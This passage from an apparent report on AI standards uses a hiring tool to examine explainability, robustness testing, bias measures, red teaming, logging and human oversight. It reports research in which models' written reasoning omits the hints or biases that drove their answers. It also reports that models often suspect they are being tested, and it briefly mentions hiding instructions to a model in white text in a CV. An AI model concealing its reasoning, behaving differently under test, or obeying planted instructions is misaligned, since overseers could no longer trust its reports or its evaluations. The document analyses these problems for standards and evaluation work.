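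The requirement "The system shall be explainable" therefore defines little beyond the system it applies to, which is a numbered version of the hiring tool. The drafters would have to name the audience, the method and the baseline, then set a minimum accuracy. They would also need a test of accuracy, but Sarpong and Commey cite research in which several popular tests ranked the same methods differently.

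Some narrower clauses would work. An assessor can replace the model's parameters with random numbers and run the explanation method again. If the explanation hardly changes, it does not depend on what the model learned. Some methods for explaining image classifiers have failed this check, but passing it proves little. Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who reports an attribution, covering the baseline, the number of samples, randomization checks of this kind and the known weaknesses. A committee could make each item a requirement. The vendor would then have to disclose that it compared the applicant with the person in 30th place, and a lawyer could question that choice.

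### Reasons that a language model writes

A vendor using a language model can have it write out its reasoning before it gives a score, then show the recruiter the text. This seems easier than other ways of explaining the score, and TS 6254 lists such methods under the heading "rationale generation as auxiliary output". Under its definitions, however, the text is a rationale only if it names what actually affected the score.

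Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a known influence to the question. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%. The researchers also trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. The model learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

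In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then asked the reverse, without planting anything in the prompts. A model that systematically answers yes to both questions, with a plausible argument each time, is rationalising. They found this pattern in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The same Claude model therefore looks almost perfect in this test but unreliable in the previous one. A standard that required "faithful reasoning" would have to specify which test to use, and the vendor would naturally prefer this one.

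*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports the result closest to the hiring case. Language models screened applicants using prompts with realistic details added, such as a company's name and an instruction to accept only the top 10%. The models then favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. They could infer race or gender from clues as slight as a college affiliation. Their written reasoning contained no sign of this, so a recruiter who read all of it would have missed the bias that a comparison of interview rates exposed.

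One experiment gives some reason to keep reading models' reasoning text anyway. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (2026) reports tests in which models had to solve problems while following instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions in its reasoning 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% in its final answers. A model with so little control would find it hard to disguise its reasoning on purpose. However, larger models had more control, and a model can leave out a cause of its answer without trying to hide it.

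### How far interpretability research has moved the limit

Interpretability research looks inside the model for the causes of its outputs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. In the terms of TS 6254, the researchers had found the rationale and the model had supplied a justification. But their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is far too few for a clause that covers every applicant.

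Researchers have had more success with narrower questions. Karvonen and Marks located the patterns inside several openly available models that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralised them while the models ran. This reduced the gaps in interview rates, usually to below 1% and always to below 2.5%. They did not need to explain any individual ranking. A vendor that rents a closed model cannot use this method because it has no access to the model's internals.

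The 2026 research has mostly made the remaining limits clearer. Sarpong and Commey's table of preferred attribution methods for each field lists none for large language models and marks the subject as an open problem. The same input can produce different outputs, attribution takes a lot of computation, and it is unclear whether the explanation should refer to words, passages or whole documents. An assessor with full access can now look for a suspected influence, such as gender, and test whether removing it changes the scores, but nobody can yet give each of three hundred applicants a complete and verified account of their ranking.

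### Readable models, counterfactuals or tests

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (Rudin, 2019) argues that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. It also disputes that interpretable models are less accurate when the data consists of meaningful features. For example, three rules based on age, sex and past offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial tool that may use more than 130 items of information.

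A standard based on Rudin's position would include a design clause such as "The vendor shall not use an opaque model where a readable one performs as well." Rudin also suggested a weaker version that would require firms to report how well a readable alternative performs. An auditor could check either clause by building or commissioning the alternative, though the committee would have to define "as well".

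Applications are free text, which readable models handle worst. The vendor could compromise by having the language model extract years of experience, degrees and employment gaps, then scoring them with a published formula. The extraction would remain opaque, but applicants could check the extracted facts against their CVs and see exactly how much a gap lowers their score. However, they would get no credit for anything the formula leaves out, which may matter most to people with unusual careers.

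*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. In the three-feature example, the applicant would have made the shortlist without the gap, or with eight more years of experience. A clause based on this proposal would apply to each output: "The vendor shall give every rejected applicant at least one change that would have put them on the shortlist." An assessor can test this unusually easily, even on a closed and opaque model, by making the change and running the tool again. If the score varies between runs, the clause sets a required success rate and the assessor repeats the test.

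There are usually many such changes, and the vendor chooses which to report. It could mention the eight years and omit the gap, just as it could choose a convenient baseline. A committee could limit this choice by requiring the vendor to report several different changes, or any feature that would have reversed the result on its own. The advice may also be useless, since nobody can undo a gap. Thackshanaramana notes that the advice would also be different under another model with the same predictions. But an applicant who learns that the gap alone kept them out has something specific to contest.

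Others would drop explanations and rely on tests. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, noted that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it was effective. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that current methods cannot reliably explain individual decisions, and that thorough validation protects patients better. For hiring, this view leads to a performance clause, which might set a minimum ratio between two groups' selection rates on a stated number of test applications.

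The evidence on written reasoning supports this view for groups, since comparing interview rates revealed what the models' own accounts left out. The view is less convincing for individuals, because a tool that passes every test can still misread a particular CV, and the applicant in 140th place can hardly point out the mistake without being told what the tool read.

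## Testing from outside: robustness, bias and red-teaming standards

Anyone who can send applications to the hiring tool can test it without reading the vendor's instructions or the model's parameters. Software engineers call this closed-box testing because the tester works only from the system's inputs and outputs. It suits opaque systems, since a tester can count bad outputs without knowing what caused them. It can also work when the vendor is secretive or doesn't agree to the test. For example, a trade union could send an employer pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the replies.

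The tester still has to recognise a bad output, which is difficult when nobody knows the correct ranking of three hundred applicants. Much of SC 42's work on testing avoids this problem by comparing the tool's outputs with each other. The tester changes something in the input that should not matter, such as the spelling of a word, and checks whether the result changes.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

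Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance when conditions change. The hiring tool lacks it if a typing error moves an applicant down forty places. ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks in three parts. Part 1, a technical report (ISO/IEC, 2021), surveys three families of method. Statistical methods measure performance over many test cases, formal methods prove mathematically that a property holds, and empirical methods, such as field trials, rely on observing the system in use. Part 2, published in August 2023, covers formal methods. Part 3, on statistical methods, reached the enquiry stage with a draft dated 8 December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025).

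Under the Part 3 draft, the vendor defines the tool's domain, meaning the kinds of application it should handle. The vendor then lists the disturbances the tool should withstand, such as typing errors or odd page layouts, and sets a threshold for each. It must test the disturbances separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. After release, the vendor must regularly collect data that represents real use and repeat the tests against the same thresholds, more often if the risk is higher.

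The draft also distinguishes between conditions inside and outside the domain. In its example of a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany, background noise is inside the domain and an Austrian speaker is outside it. Testing the recogniser on Austrians tells buyers what to expect without implying that it was designed for them. Similarly, a vendor that designed its tool for office jobs could report how the tool handles applications from nurses.

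One way to measure robustness is to compare the system's accuracy under normal and disturbed conditions, which requires knowing the correct answers. Another, which doesn't, is to count how often a disturbance changes the output. The vendor could take 2,000 applications, swap two neighbouring letters in each and find that 60 of them move between shortlist and rejection, a failure rate of 3%. Under the draft, the tool "shall be considered robust" in this respect if the rate is below a threshold that the vendor chooses in advance and justifies by the task, the context and good practice. The same 3% would therefore pass if the vendor had chosen 5% and fail if it had chosen 2%. ISO/IEC gives no figure, and recommends two of the draft's more mathematical methods only for comparing one model with another.

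A hiring tool that gave every applicant the same score would be robust to typing errors, but it would not be a good tool. Part 2 therefore pairs stability, the extent to which outputs stay the same when inputs change, with sensitivity, the extent to which they vary. The hiring tool should be stable when someone misspells "university" and sensitive when someone adds a degree. A note under the published definition wrongly describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its output when the change in the input is informative.

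### A proof for a very small network

Testing can show that a system usually withstands a disturbance, but ISO/IEC (2023) points out in Part 2 that proving it requires formal analysis. Formal methods need the network's parameters, so they don't work on a closed box, but they can work on an opaque system because nobody has to understand what the parameters represent.

A network with two inputs, x and y, and two neurons is small enough to check by hand:

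first neuron = max(0, x + y)

second neuron = max(0, x − y)

score = first neuron − second neuron

Each neuron passes on its sum if positive and zero otherwise. The tool shortlists anyone with a score above zero. An applicant with x = 3 and y = 1 scores 4 − 2 = 2 and is shortlisted. The property to prove is that changing one or both inputs by up to 0.4 cannot reverse this decision.

Within that distance, x lies between 2.6 and 3.4, and y between 0.6 and 1.4. The first neuron's value is therefore between 3.2 and 4.8, and the second's between 1.2 and 2.8. The score is at least 3.2 − 2.8 = 0.4, so the applicant stays on the shortlist. This calculation covers every input within that distance, and there are infinitely many of them, too many to test individually.

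If the distance grows to 0.6, the same method gives a lowest possible score of 2.8 − 3.2 = −0.4, which neither proves nor disproves the property. The method combines the lowest value of the first neuron, which needs x = 2.4, with the highest value of the second, which needs x = 3.6, and no applicant can have both. A more exact method uses the fact that both neurons stay positive throughout, so the score is (x + y) − (x − y) = 2y. Since y is at least 0.4, the score is at least 0.8 and the property holds. At a distance of 1.2 the property fails, because an applicant with x = 3 and y = −0.2 scores 2.8 − 3.2 = −0.4 and drops off the shortlist.

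A formal method in Part 2 ends in a proof, an inconclusive answer or a counterexample. In a draft of 42119-3, a specification on verifying AI systems, ISO/IEC (2025) describes the choice between calculating with ranges and using exact solvers. Calculating with ranges is sound, meaning that it never reports a false proof, but it can miss a true one. Exact solvers miss fewer but can handle only smaller networks.

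The exact method must determine which neurons are positive and which are zero. Two neurons have four combinations, and three hundred have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but the problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. The range method stays fast, but its ranges tend to widen with every layer until they include both decisions. Large language models have billions of parameters and many layers, so neither method extends to them easily.

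Permitted changes are also harder to define for text, a difficulty that faster computers would not remove. A change of 0.4 is well defined for a number but has no obvious equivalent for a CV. A committee could instead list permitted changes, such as replacing any of 50 words with one of two synonyms. That would allow 3⁵⁰ versions, or about 7 × 10²³, and the experts would have to agree that every replacement preserves the meaning.

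The proof above also concerns a single applicant. ISO/IEC calls such a property local and warns that the guarantee does not extend to other samples. A global property covers all possible inputs. Developers can state one for a system that prevents aircraft collisions, where each input has a clear meaning, but this is harder when the inputs are pixels or fragments of words. Formal methods therefore suit small networks with a few meaningful inputs. For the hiring tool, the vendor will have to rely mostly on testing.

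### What 30,000 clean trials establish

Suppose the tool fails on a share p of applications, and a tester tries n applications drawn at random and independently. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would still occur 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Testing 300 applications without a failure supports the claim that the tool fails on fewer than 1% of applications. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 applications without a failure, or about 47,000 if one of them fails. With 300 applicants per vacancy, a tool that only just meets this limit would fail about one person every 33 vacancies.

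A standard also has to deal with retests. A tool that fails on average once in 10,000 applications has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. If the vendor may try fourteen times with fresh samples, it will more likely than not have at least one clean run to show the auditor. Requiring a clean run would also reject some good tools. One that fails once in 100,000 applications, ten times better than required, would produce a failure in about a quarter of such tests. A sound clause would set the sample size, the number of failures allowed and the number of attempts, and require the vendor to report every attempt.

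The calculation assumes independent trials, so running each of 1,000 applications thirty times does not count as 30,000 trials. If the tool always makes the same mistake on the same application, the bound is 3/1,000, thirty times weaker than the 3/30,000 that independent trials would give.

The bound also holds only for inputs like those in the test. If 2% of the 30,000 test applications come from people with foreign degrees, a clean result for those 600 people supports a bound of only 0.5% on the failure rate for that group. If the sample contains none of them, the tool could misread every foreign degree, and the vendor could still report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. An applicant who tries to trick the tool, for example by hiding an instruction to the model in white text, is not a random draw, so even if a weakness affects only one in a million ordinary applications, its rarity offers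 little protection.

Functional safety, which covers functions that prevent injury, such as stopping a robot arm when someone comes near, already has numerical limits. At one of the stricter levels in IEC 61508, the field's general standard, a function in continuous operation must have fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take thirty million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years on one machine. Engineers can estimate the failure rate of conventional electronics from the known rates of the components, but learned parameters have no such rates. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42 approved work on a technical report about AI in functional safety, TR 5469, in April 2020. The report came out in 2024 and covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing one, and conventional safety functions that guard equipment under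 AI control. The last is probably the easiest to certify, because an assessor can check a switch that cuts the power without having to understand the AI. In April 2023, SC 42 agreed to hold a vote on a successor that would set requirements, which became the TS 22440 project, and to form a joint group with the IEC subcommittee responsible for 61508.

### Bias: one tool, three measures

The technical report TR 24027 (2021) defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people or groups". ISO/IEC (2025) repeats this definition in the testing specification TS 42119-2. The definition is neutral, so even a tool that ranks nurses above accountants for a nursing job counts as biased. The specification TS 12791, which SC 42 agreed to put to a vote in October 2021 and published three years later, is therefore about "unwanted bias". TR 24027 describes several ways to measure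 bias, and TS 12791 describes ways to reduce it, from preparing the data to adjusting the finished model's outputs. Neither document sets a single measure and limit that every tool must meet.

The choice of measure can decide whether a tool passes. As in the earlier example, half of group A and 30% of group B are suitable for the job, and the tool shortlists 80% of suitable and 20% of unsuitable applicants from group A. Its selection rate for group A is therefore 50%, and its precision, the share of shortlisted people who are suitable, is 80%. The vendor can adjust the cut-off score for group B to equalise the error rates, the selection rates or the precision.

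| What the vendor equalises | Suitable B applicants shortlisted | Unsuitable B applicants shortlisted | Selection rate for B | Precision for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 80% | 20% | 38% | 63% |
| Selection rates | 90% | 33% | 50% | 54% |
| Precision | 60% | 6% | 22.5% | 80% |

Each version passes one test and fails the other two. Better engineering will not usually remove the conflict, as the arithmetic for error rates and precision shows. The odds that a shortlisted applicant is suitable equal the odds for the whole group, multiplied by the share of suitable applicants who are shortlisted and divided by the share of unsuitable applicants who are. For group A this gives 1 × 80/20 = 4, or four suitable applicants for every unsuitable one. For group B, with the same error rates, it gives 3/7 × 80/20 ≈ 1.7. If the groups start with different odds, equal error rates lead to unequal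 precision unless the tool shortlists no unsuitable applicants.

The measures also favour different people. An employer who wants to avoid wasted interviews will prefer equal precision. A suitable applicant from group B would do worst under that measure, with a 40% chance of rejection, compared with 20% for a suitable applicant from group A. This version of the tool would also fail the American four-fifths rule badly, with a ratio of 0.45. Yet its vendor could truthfully advertise that shortlisted candidates from both groups are equally likely to be suitable.

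The clause "The vendor shall test the tool for bias" therefore specifies little. An auditor could accept a report on any of the three versions, and the vendor would choose the measure after seeing the results. Requiring the vendor to report all the figures in the table would be better, even if the standard set no limit on them, because a regulator or an applicant's lawyer could then apply the measure that the law prescribes. The figures would still depend on who counts as suitable. If suitability is based on a prejudiced manager's past decisions, the tool can score well by repeating those decisions.

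Testing with paired applications avoids the need to judge who is suitable. The tester changes only the name on a CV and counts how often the decision changes. The Part 3 draft of ISO/IEC 24029 calls such inputs "minimal pairs", and a committee could use its method almost unchanged for a bias test. But a name is only one clue to a person's background, so changing it will not reveal whether the tool penalises gaps in employment, which may affect women more than men.

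### Testing generative AI: the 42119 series

SC 42 is collecting its general testing documents in the ISO/IEC 42119 series. It wrote Part 2, the overview, with JTC 1's software engineering subcommittee and published it in November 2025 as a 34-page technical specification. The specification requires firms to follow the existing ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 standards for software test procedures and documentation, and adds tests of the data and the model to the usual tests of code.

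In this risk-based approach, the vendor lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious each problem is, ranks the problems and chooses a treatment for each. The treatment is often a test, but ISO/IEC allows that the best one may be something else, including accepting the risk. A vendor could record that the tool may rank older applicants too low, judge this unlikely and never test for it. An auditor would find the entry and could question it, much as with the risk assessment in ISO/IEC 42001.

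The other parts are unfinished. In April 2022, SC 42 agreed to hold a vote on the proposal for what is now Part 3, on verification. The final draft went to a vote in the summer of 2025 but then returned to the committee. ISO/IEC (2026) registered a second final draft in February 2026, which was still the latest version six months later. Part 7 will give guidance on red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, including how to plan the exercise, choose lines of attack and report the findings. ISO/IEC (2025) registered the project in April 2025, and it was still at the same early stage sixteen months later.

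Part 8 matters most for the hiring tool. It covers systems that use generative AI to answer text prompts with text, and the proposal names employment as one of the sectors that use them. Singapore proposed it, building on its own testing tools, including AI Verify and a starter kit for testing applications based on language models. ISO/IEC (2025) closed the vote on the proposal in June 2025, and work began that September. IMDA and EnterpriseSG presented it in April 2026 as the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI, though it will be a technical specification, not a full international standard.

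SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* reported that the Singapore plenary discussed the project. ISO/IEC still listed it as newly registered in July 2026, although the working group had prepared a draft by June. The project has 36 months to reach a final draft, so work could continue until September 2028.

The proposal combines benchmarking with red teaming. Benchmarking runs a fixed set of prompts and scores the answers against criteria chosen in advance. For the hiring tool, testers could submit 5,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count how often the score changes. In red teaming, people or other models invent prompts as they go, adapting them to the answers they get. A tester might hide instructions in a CV and, if that fails, try it in another language. The specification will cover only attacks made through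 prompts, not others such as corrupting the training data. It will also explain how to interpret and document results, and what each method can and cannot detect.

A benchmark produces a rate, and a tester can apply the 3/n rule to it. But a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. Red teaming can uncover problems that nobody thought to put in a benchmark, but its results are hard to compare. If one team finds twelve ways to trick its tool and another finds none, the second team may have had a safer tool, less time or less skill. If a standard required that a red team find no weaknesses, vendors would have an incentive to hire less skilled testers.

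A standard can instead specify the exercise. A clause might read, "Three testers who did not help to build the tool shall each spend 40 hours trying to change an applicant's ranking by improper means, and shall record every attempt." An auditor can check the contracts, the hours and the records. But Part 8 is likely to contain fewer numbers than this clause. According to the proposal, ISO/IEC will set out what an assessment must achieve, without quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. The project aims for consistency and comparable results, and it is hard to see how a test with 50 prompts could be comparable to one with 50,000. At the least, the specification would have to require firms to report how many prompts they used.

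The applicant gains little directly from this testing, because the results go to the vendor and perhaps the employer. A published failure rate could still support a complaint on behalf of a group.

### Why the standards seldom set pass marks

SC 42 had recognised the problem by October 2019, when it asked two working groups to study how to express requirements and acceptance criteria for AI systems, as opposed to traditional ones. Six years later, the draft of 24029-3 still let the organisation under assessment set the threshold.

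The standards leave out figures partly because of the committee's broad remit, the differences between national laws, and the voting rules. National bodies may vote against a draft because they disagree with a specific figure, so leaving it out makes it easier to reach the two-thirds majority.

There are also technical reasons. Nobody has established how a 3% failure rate in a spelling test relates to harm in recruitment. A limit based on the best models at the start of a project may be trivial to meet by the time the standard is published. Any test questions printed in the standard would soon appear in training data.

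These reasons explain the lack of a universal pass mark better than the lack of any number at all. The sample size needed for a given level of confidence can be calculated, and it doesn't depend on national law or the latest model. SC 42 could require every firm that claims a failure rate to report the number of trials, the number of failures and the upper bound on the rate. It could also require firms to publish their thresholds before testing, so buyers could see which vendor allowed 5% and which allowed 2%. A regulator or a committee for a particular industry could then set the limit, as IEC 61508 does for machinery.

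A pass mark is useful only if the system behaves the same way in the test as in ordinary use. Testers can assume this in a temperature test on a plug, because the plug cannot detect that it is being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model often considers that it may be under test. This weakens any requirement based on test results, because good behaviour in the test may not carry over to ordinary use. Testers can make their cases look more realistic, though a model may still notice small differences. The duty in the 24029-3 draft to keep testing on data from real use may be more helpful. The vendor could rerun a sample of last month's genuine applications with only the names changed, which would give the model fewer clues that it was being tested.

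## Logs, human oversight and recourse

A vendor that retests its hiring tool on last month's applications may find and fix a fault without telling the people it affected. The applicant ranked 140th has only a rejection e-mail to start from. To get a correction or compensation, that person must first learn that software did the ranking, obtain a record of it, get a reason and reach somebody who can change the result.

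### Learning that software did the ranking

An auditor could check the clause "Every job advertisement shall state whether software will rank the applications" by reading the advertisements, but no SC 42 standard appears to contain a clause like this. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a firm decide which interested parties to inform, so a duty to notify applicants has to come from law. The EU's AI Act will require employers to tell applicants when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them, though the EU has postponed this duty past its original start date of August 2026.

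New York City has enforced a similar rule since July 2023. Employers must notify candidates who live in the city before an automated tool screens them, and must publish a bias audit of the tool. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the employers that posted neither were breaking the law. A clause that applied to any ranking software would reduce this uncertainty.

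### What ISO/IEC 24970 would record

An applicant who knows about the tool can ask for the record of the ranking. ISO/IEC 24970 will set requirements for such records. National bodies voted on the enquiry draft, *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2025), from November 2025 to February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the text had just reached the final-draft stage, and ISO/IEC's listing, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, still showed it there in September.

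The enquiry draft sorts the triggers for a log entry into three groups.

| Source of the trigger | Examples in the draft | Example for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, unusual inputs, user requests and their outcomes | The recruiter requests a ranking and the tool returns it |
| Automated monitoring | Unwanted bias, inputs outside the tool's domain, drift in the model | A monitor detects a fall in one group's selection rate |
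| Human oversight | Interventions by people | The recruiter moves an applicant up the list |

The vendor chooses which events to log based on risk, and must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. Related entries, such as an application, its score and the rejection e-mail, must be traceable to each other, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the tool's purpose and technically feasible. An auditor would probably accept a written justification, a specification of the log's structure and a sample of matching entries. A vendor that never listed wrongful rejection as a risk could therefore justify logging very little.

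VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, describes what each log must contain. Along with time stamps and the identity of the component, much of it concerns faults, such as error codes, severity and attempts at recovery. This helps an engineer repair a crashed system, but a tool that misreads a foreign degree and keeps running produces no error code.

The standard is unlikely to specify how long a vendor must keep its logs. The enquiry draft requires the documentation to include a retention policy, and VDE notes that only logs needed for legal or regulatory purposes require long-term storage. The AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems, unless other laws provide otherwise. In France, a victim of discrimination at work has five years to sue after the discrimination comes to light, so the logs could be deleted long before that period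 ends.

The draft has headings on access to logs for AI providers, AI users and third parties. An AI user is an organisation or other entity that uses the product, which here means the employer. Applicants have no heading, even though ISO/IEC lists "user redress" as a possible objective of logging. An applicant might qualify as a third party, but according to VDE, third parties need permission and must guarantee secure storage, confidentiality and later deletion. A court-appointed expert could meet these conditions more easily than an applicant.

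### What happened, but not why

Suppose the applicant's lawyer obtains the log. It shows that version 4.2 of the tool received the application at 10:14 on 3 March, recorded four years' experience, a degree and a gap in employment, gave a score of 38 and ranked the applicant 140th. It does not show whether the gap affected the score.

With conventional software, a programmer could trace the logged input through the written rules to the score, but a learned model has no such rules. The vendor could log every intermediate number in the model's calculation, at great expense, but the lawyer would then have billions of unlabelled figures. If the log includes reasons that the model wrote, they may omit what influenced the score.

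A good log does make an experiment possible, because an expert with the exact input and the same version of the tool can delete the gap and run the application again. Since the model's answers vary, the expert would run both versions many times. If the original reaches the top thirty in 4 of 200 runs and the version without the gap does so in 150, the gap clearly mattered.

This requires a working copy of the old version. If a vendor rents its model, the developer may withdraw it, leaving a log of a system that nobody can run any more. The expert also needs the scores of the other 299 applicants, because an applicant's rank depends on them. The draft has no separate clause on keeping old versions. A committee could add one: "The vendor shall be able to rerun any logged decision for as long as it keeps the log." An auditor could then pick ten old rankings and ask the vendor to rerun them.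 Small vendors would have to negotiate access to old versions with their model developers, and some would fail.

### Controllability and human oversight

TS 8200, published in 2024, specifies how to make an automated AI system controllable, so that someone can intervene in its operation. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42 had agreed to put the proposal to a vote in spring 2021. The specification defines control points as the parts of a system where someone can intervene. A controller engages control by taking over a set of these points and disengages by releasing them. TS 8200 also covers the resources a handover requires, uncertainty during the handover and ways to test it.

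These ideas fit a vehicle that hands the steering to its driver better than they fit a hiring tool, but the recruiter needs control points too, which might include a button that stops the automatic rejections and a way to add someone to the shortlist. An auditor can press the button. The controller has to be authorised, which excludes the applicant. The definition also allows for "another external agent", which could be a second piece of software.

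ISO/IEC 42105 is meant to build on this. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) covers human control and monitoring throughout a system's life, in any organisation. The enquiry ballot opened on 24 November 2025, and the German standards body took public comments until 16 February 2026. ISO's monthly bulletin (2026) does not list 42105 among the final drafts sent out or the standards published in July 2026, so the working group was probably still revising it. Because 42105 is guidance, auditors will not be able to certify compliance with it. A separate European draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers oversight for the purposes of the AI Act.

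Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed research on accountability and found that authors often call for human oversight without specifying who reviews an output, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule it. A clause could specify all three, for example: "A person who can read the whole application and add it to the shortlist without further approval shall review every contested ranking." An auditor could check the reviewer's job description and access rights, but these do not show whether the reviewer notices mistakes.

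### Whether people correct wrong outputs

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this in hiring. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, with recommendations from a simulated AI system. The candidates under comparison were equally qualified. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the system favoured one racial group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases.

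The participants had no real vacancy to fill and may have been less careful than professionals would be. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

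Improving an AI tool can make human oversight of it worse. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 CVs with AI recommendations of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one, apparently because they made less effort. An update that improves a hiring tool could therefore mean that fewer people check for its remaining mistakes.

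Expertise only partly protects people from following an AI system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the ratings were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

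The best evidence on the other side comes from ordinary work rather than an experiment. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a computer-generated risk score. For a time, a software fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. These workers had heard the call and could consult the family's records, so they had grounds for doubting the score, unlike a recruiter who sees only a score.

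Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better where people alone outperformed the AI. Adding a reviewer therefore makes most sense for tasks the reviewer is good at, and an employer would have to measure how well the reviewer does them.

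A standard could require organizations to measure how often human reviewers catch errors. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and record whether the screeners notice. An employer could similarly plant fifty applications with known errors and count how many the recruiter corrects, without needing access to the model.

The applicant in 140th place has a simpler problem, because the recruiter reads only the top thirty applications and so cannot correct a mistake in ranking this one. Reading a random 20 of the other 270 would help reveal a faulty tool. If one in ten of the 270 deserved a place on the shortlist, about 88% of such samples would include at least one of them. But the sample would probably miss this particular applicant, who would still have to complain.

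### Complaints

ISO/IEC 42001 has two controls on complaints. One requires a process for reporting concerns about the firm's role in an AI system. Its guidance recommends timely responses, protection from reprisals and investigators with the power to resolve matters, but it is intended for the firm's own employees and contractors. The other control requires the firm to give interested parties a way to report adverse impacts. An auditor would probably accept a working web form and a list of the reports received. The control does not require the firm to reply or to reconsider the ranking.

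ISO 10002, a general standard on handling customers' complaints, supplies much of what is missing. It recommends that a firm let people complain for free, acknowledge, track and investigate each complaint, give a decision, and tell dissatisfied complainants what else they can do. A companion standard, ISO 10003, covers disputes that go to an outside body. Both are guidelines, however, and assume that the complainant is a customer. The employer is the vendor's customer, but the applicant is not a customer of either. The 2014 edition of ISO 10002 also expressly excluded employment-related disputes.

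No ISO/IEC standard on contesting AI decisions appears to exist. SC 42 agreed to hold votes on 21 proposals between October 2019 and April 2023, and none of those listed by ISO/IEC JTC 1 is about appeals or compensation. The risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency, includes a process for affected communities to appeal outcomes, but the framework is voluntary and sets no deadlines.

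*Contestable AI by Design* (2022), by Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, collects five features from earlier work that a standard might include: safeguards against harmful behaviour, interactive control over decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. Human review would be the easiest to turn into a requirement, because an auditor can submit a request and see what happens.

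### Rights in European law

European law gives the applicant rights at every step, though each has limits. Most come from the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation.

| Step | Right | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the tool | AI Act, Article 26: notice from the employer | The EU has postponed it |
| Obtain a record | GDPR, Article 15: a copy of one's own data | The employer has one month to reply, or three in complex cases |
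| Get a reason | GDPR, Article 15, and AI Act, Article 86 | Each covers only certain decisions |
| Reach someone who can change the result | GDPR, Article 22: human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | Only for solely automated decisions |
| Obtain compensation | GDPR, Article 82, and discrimination law | The applicant needs evidence |

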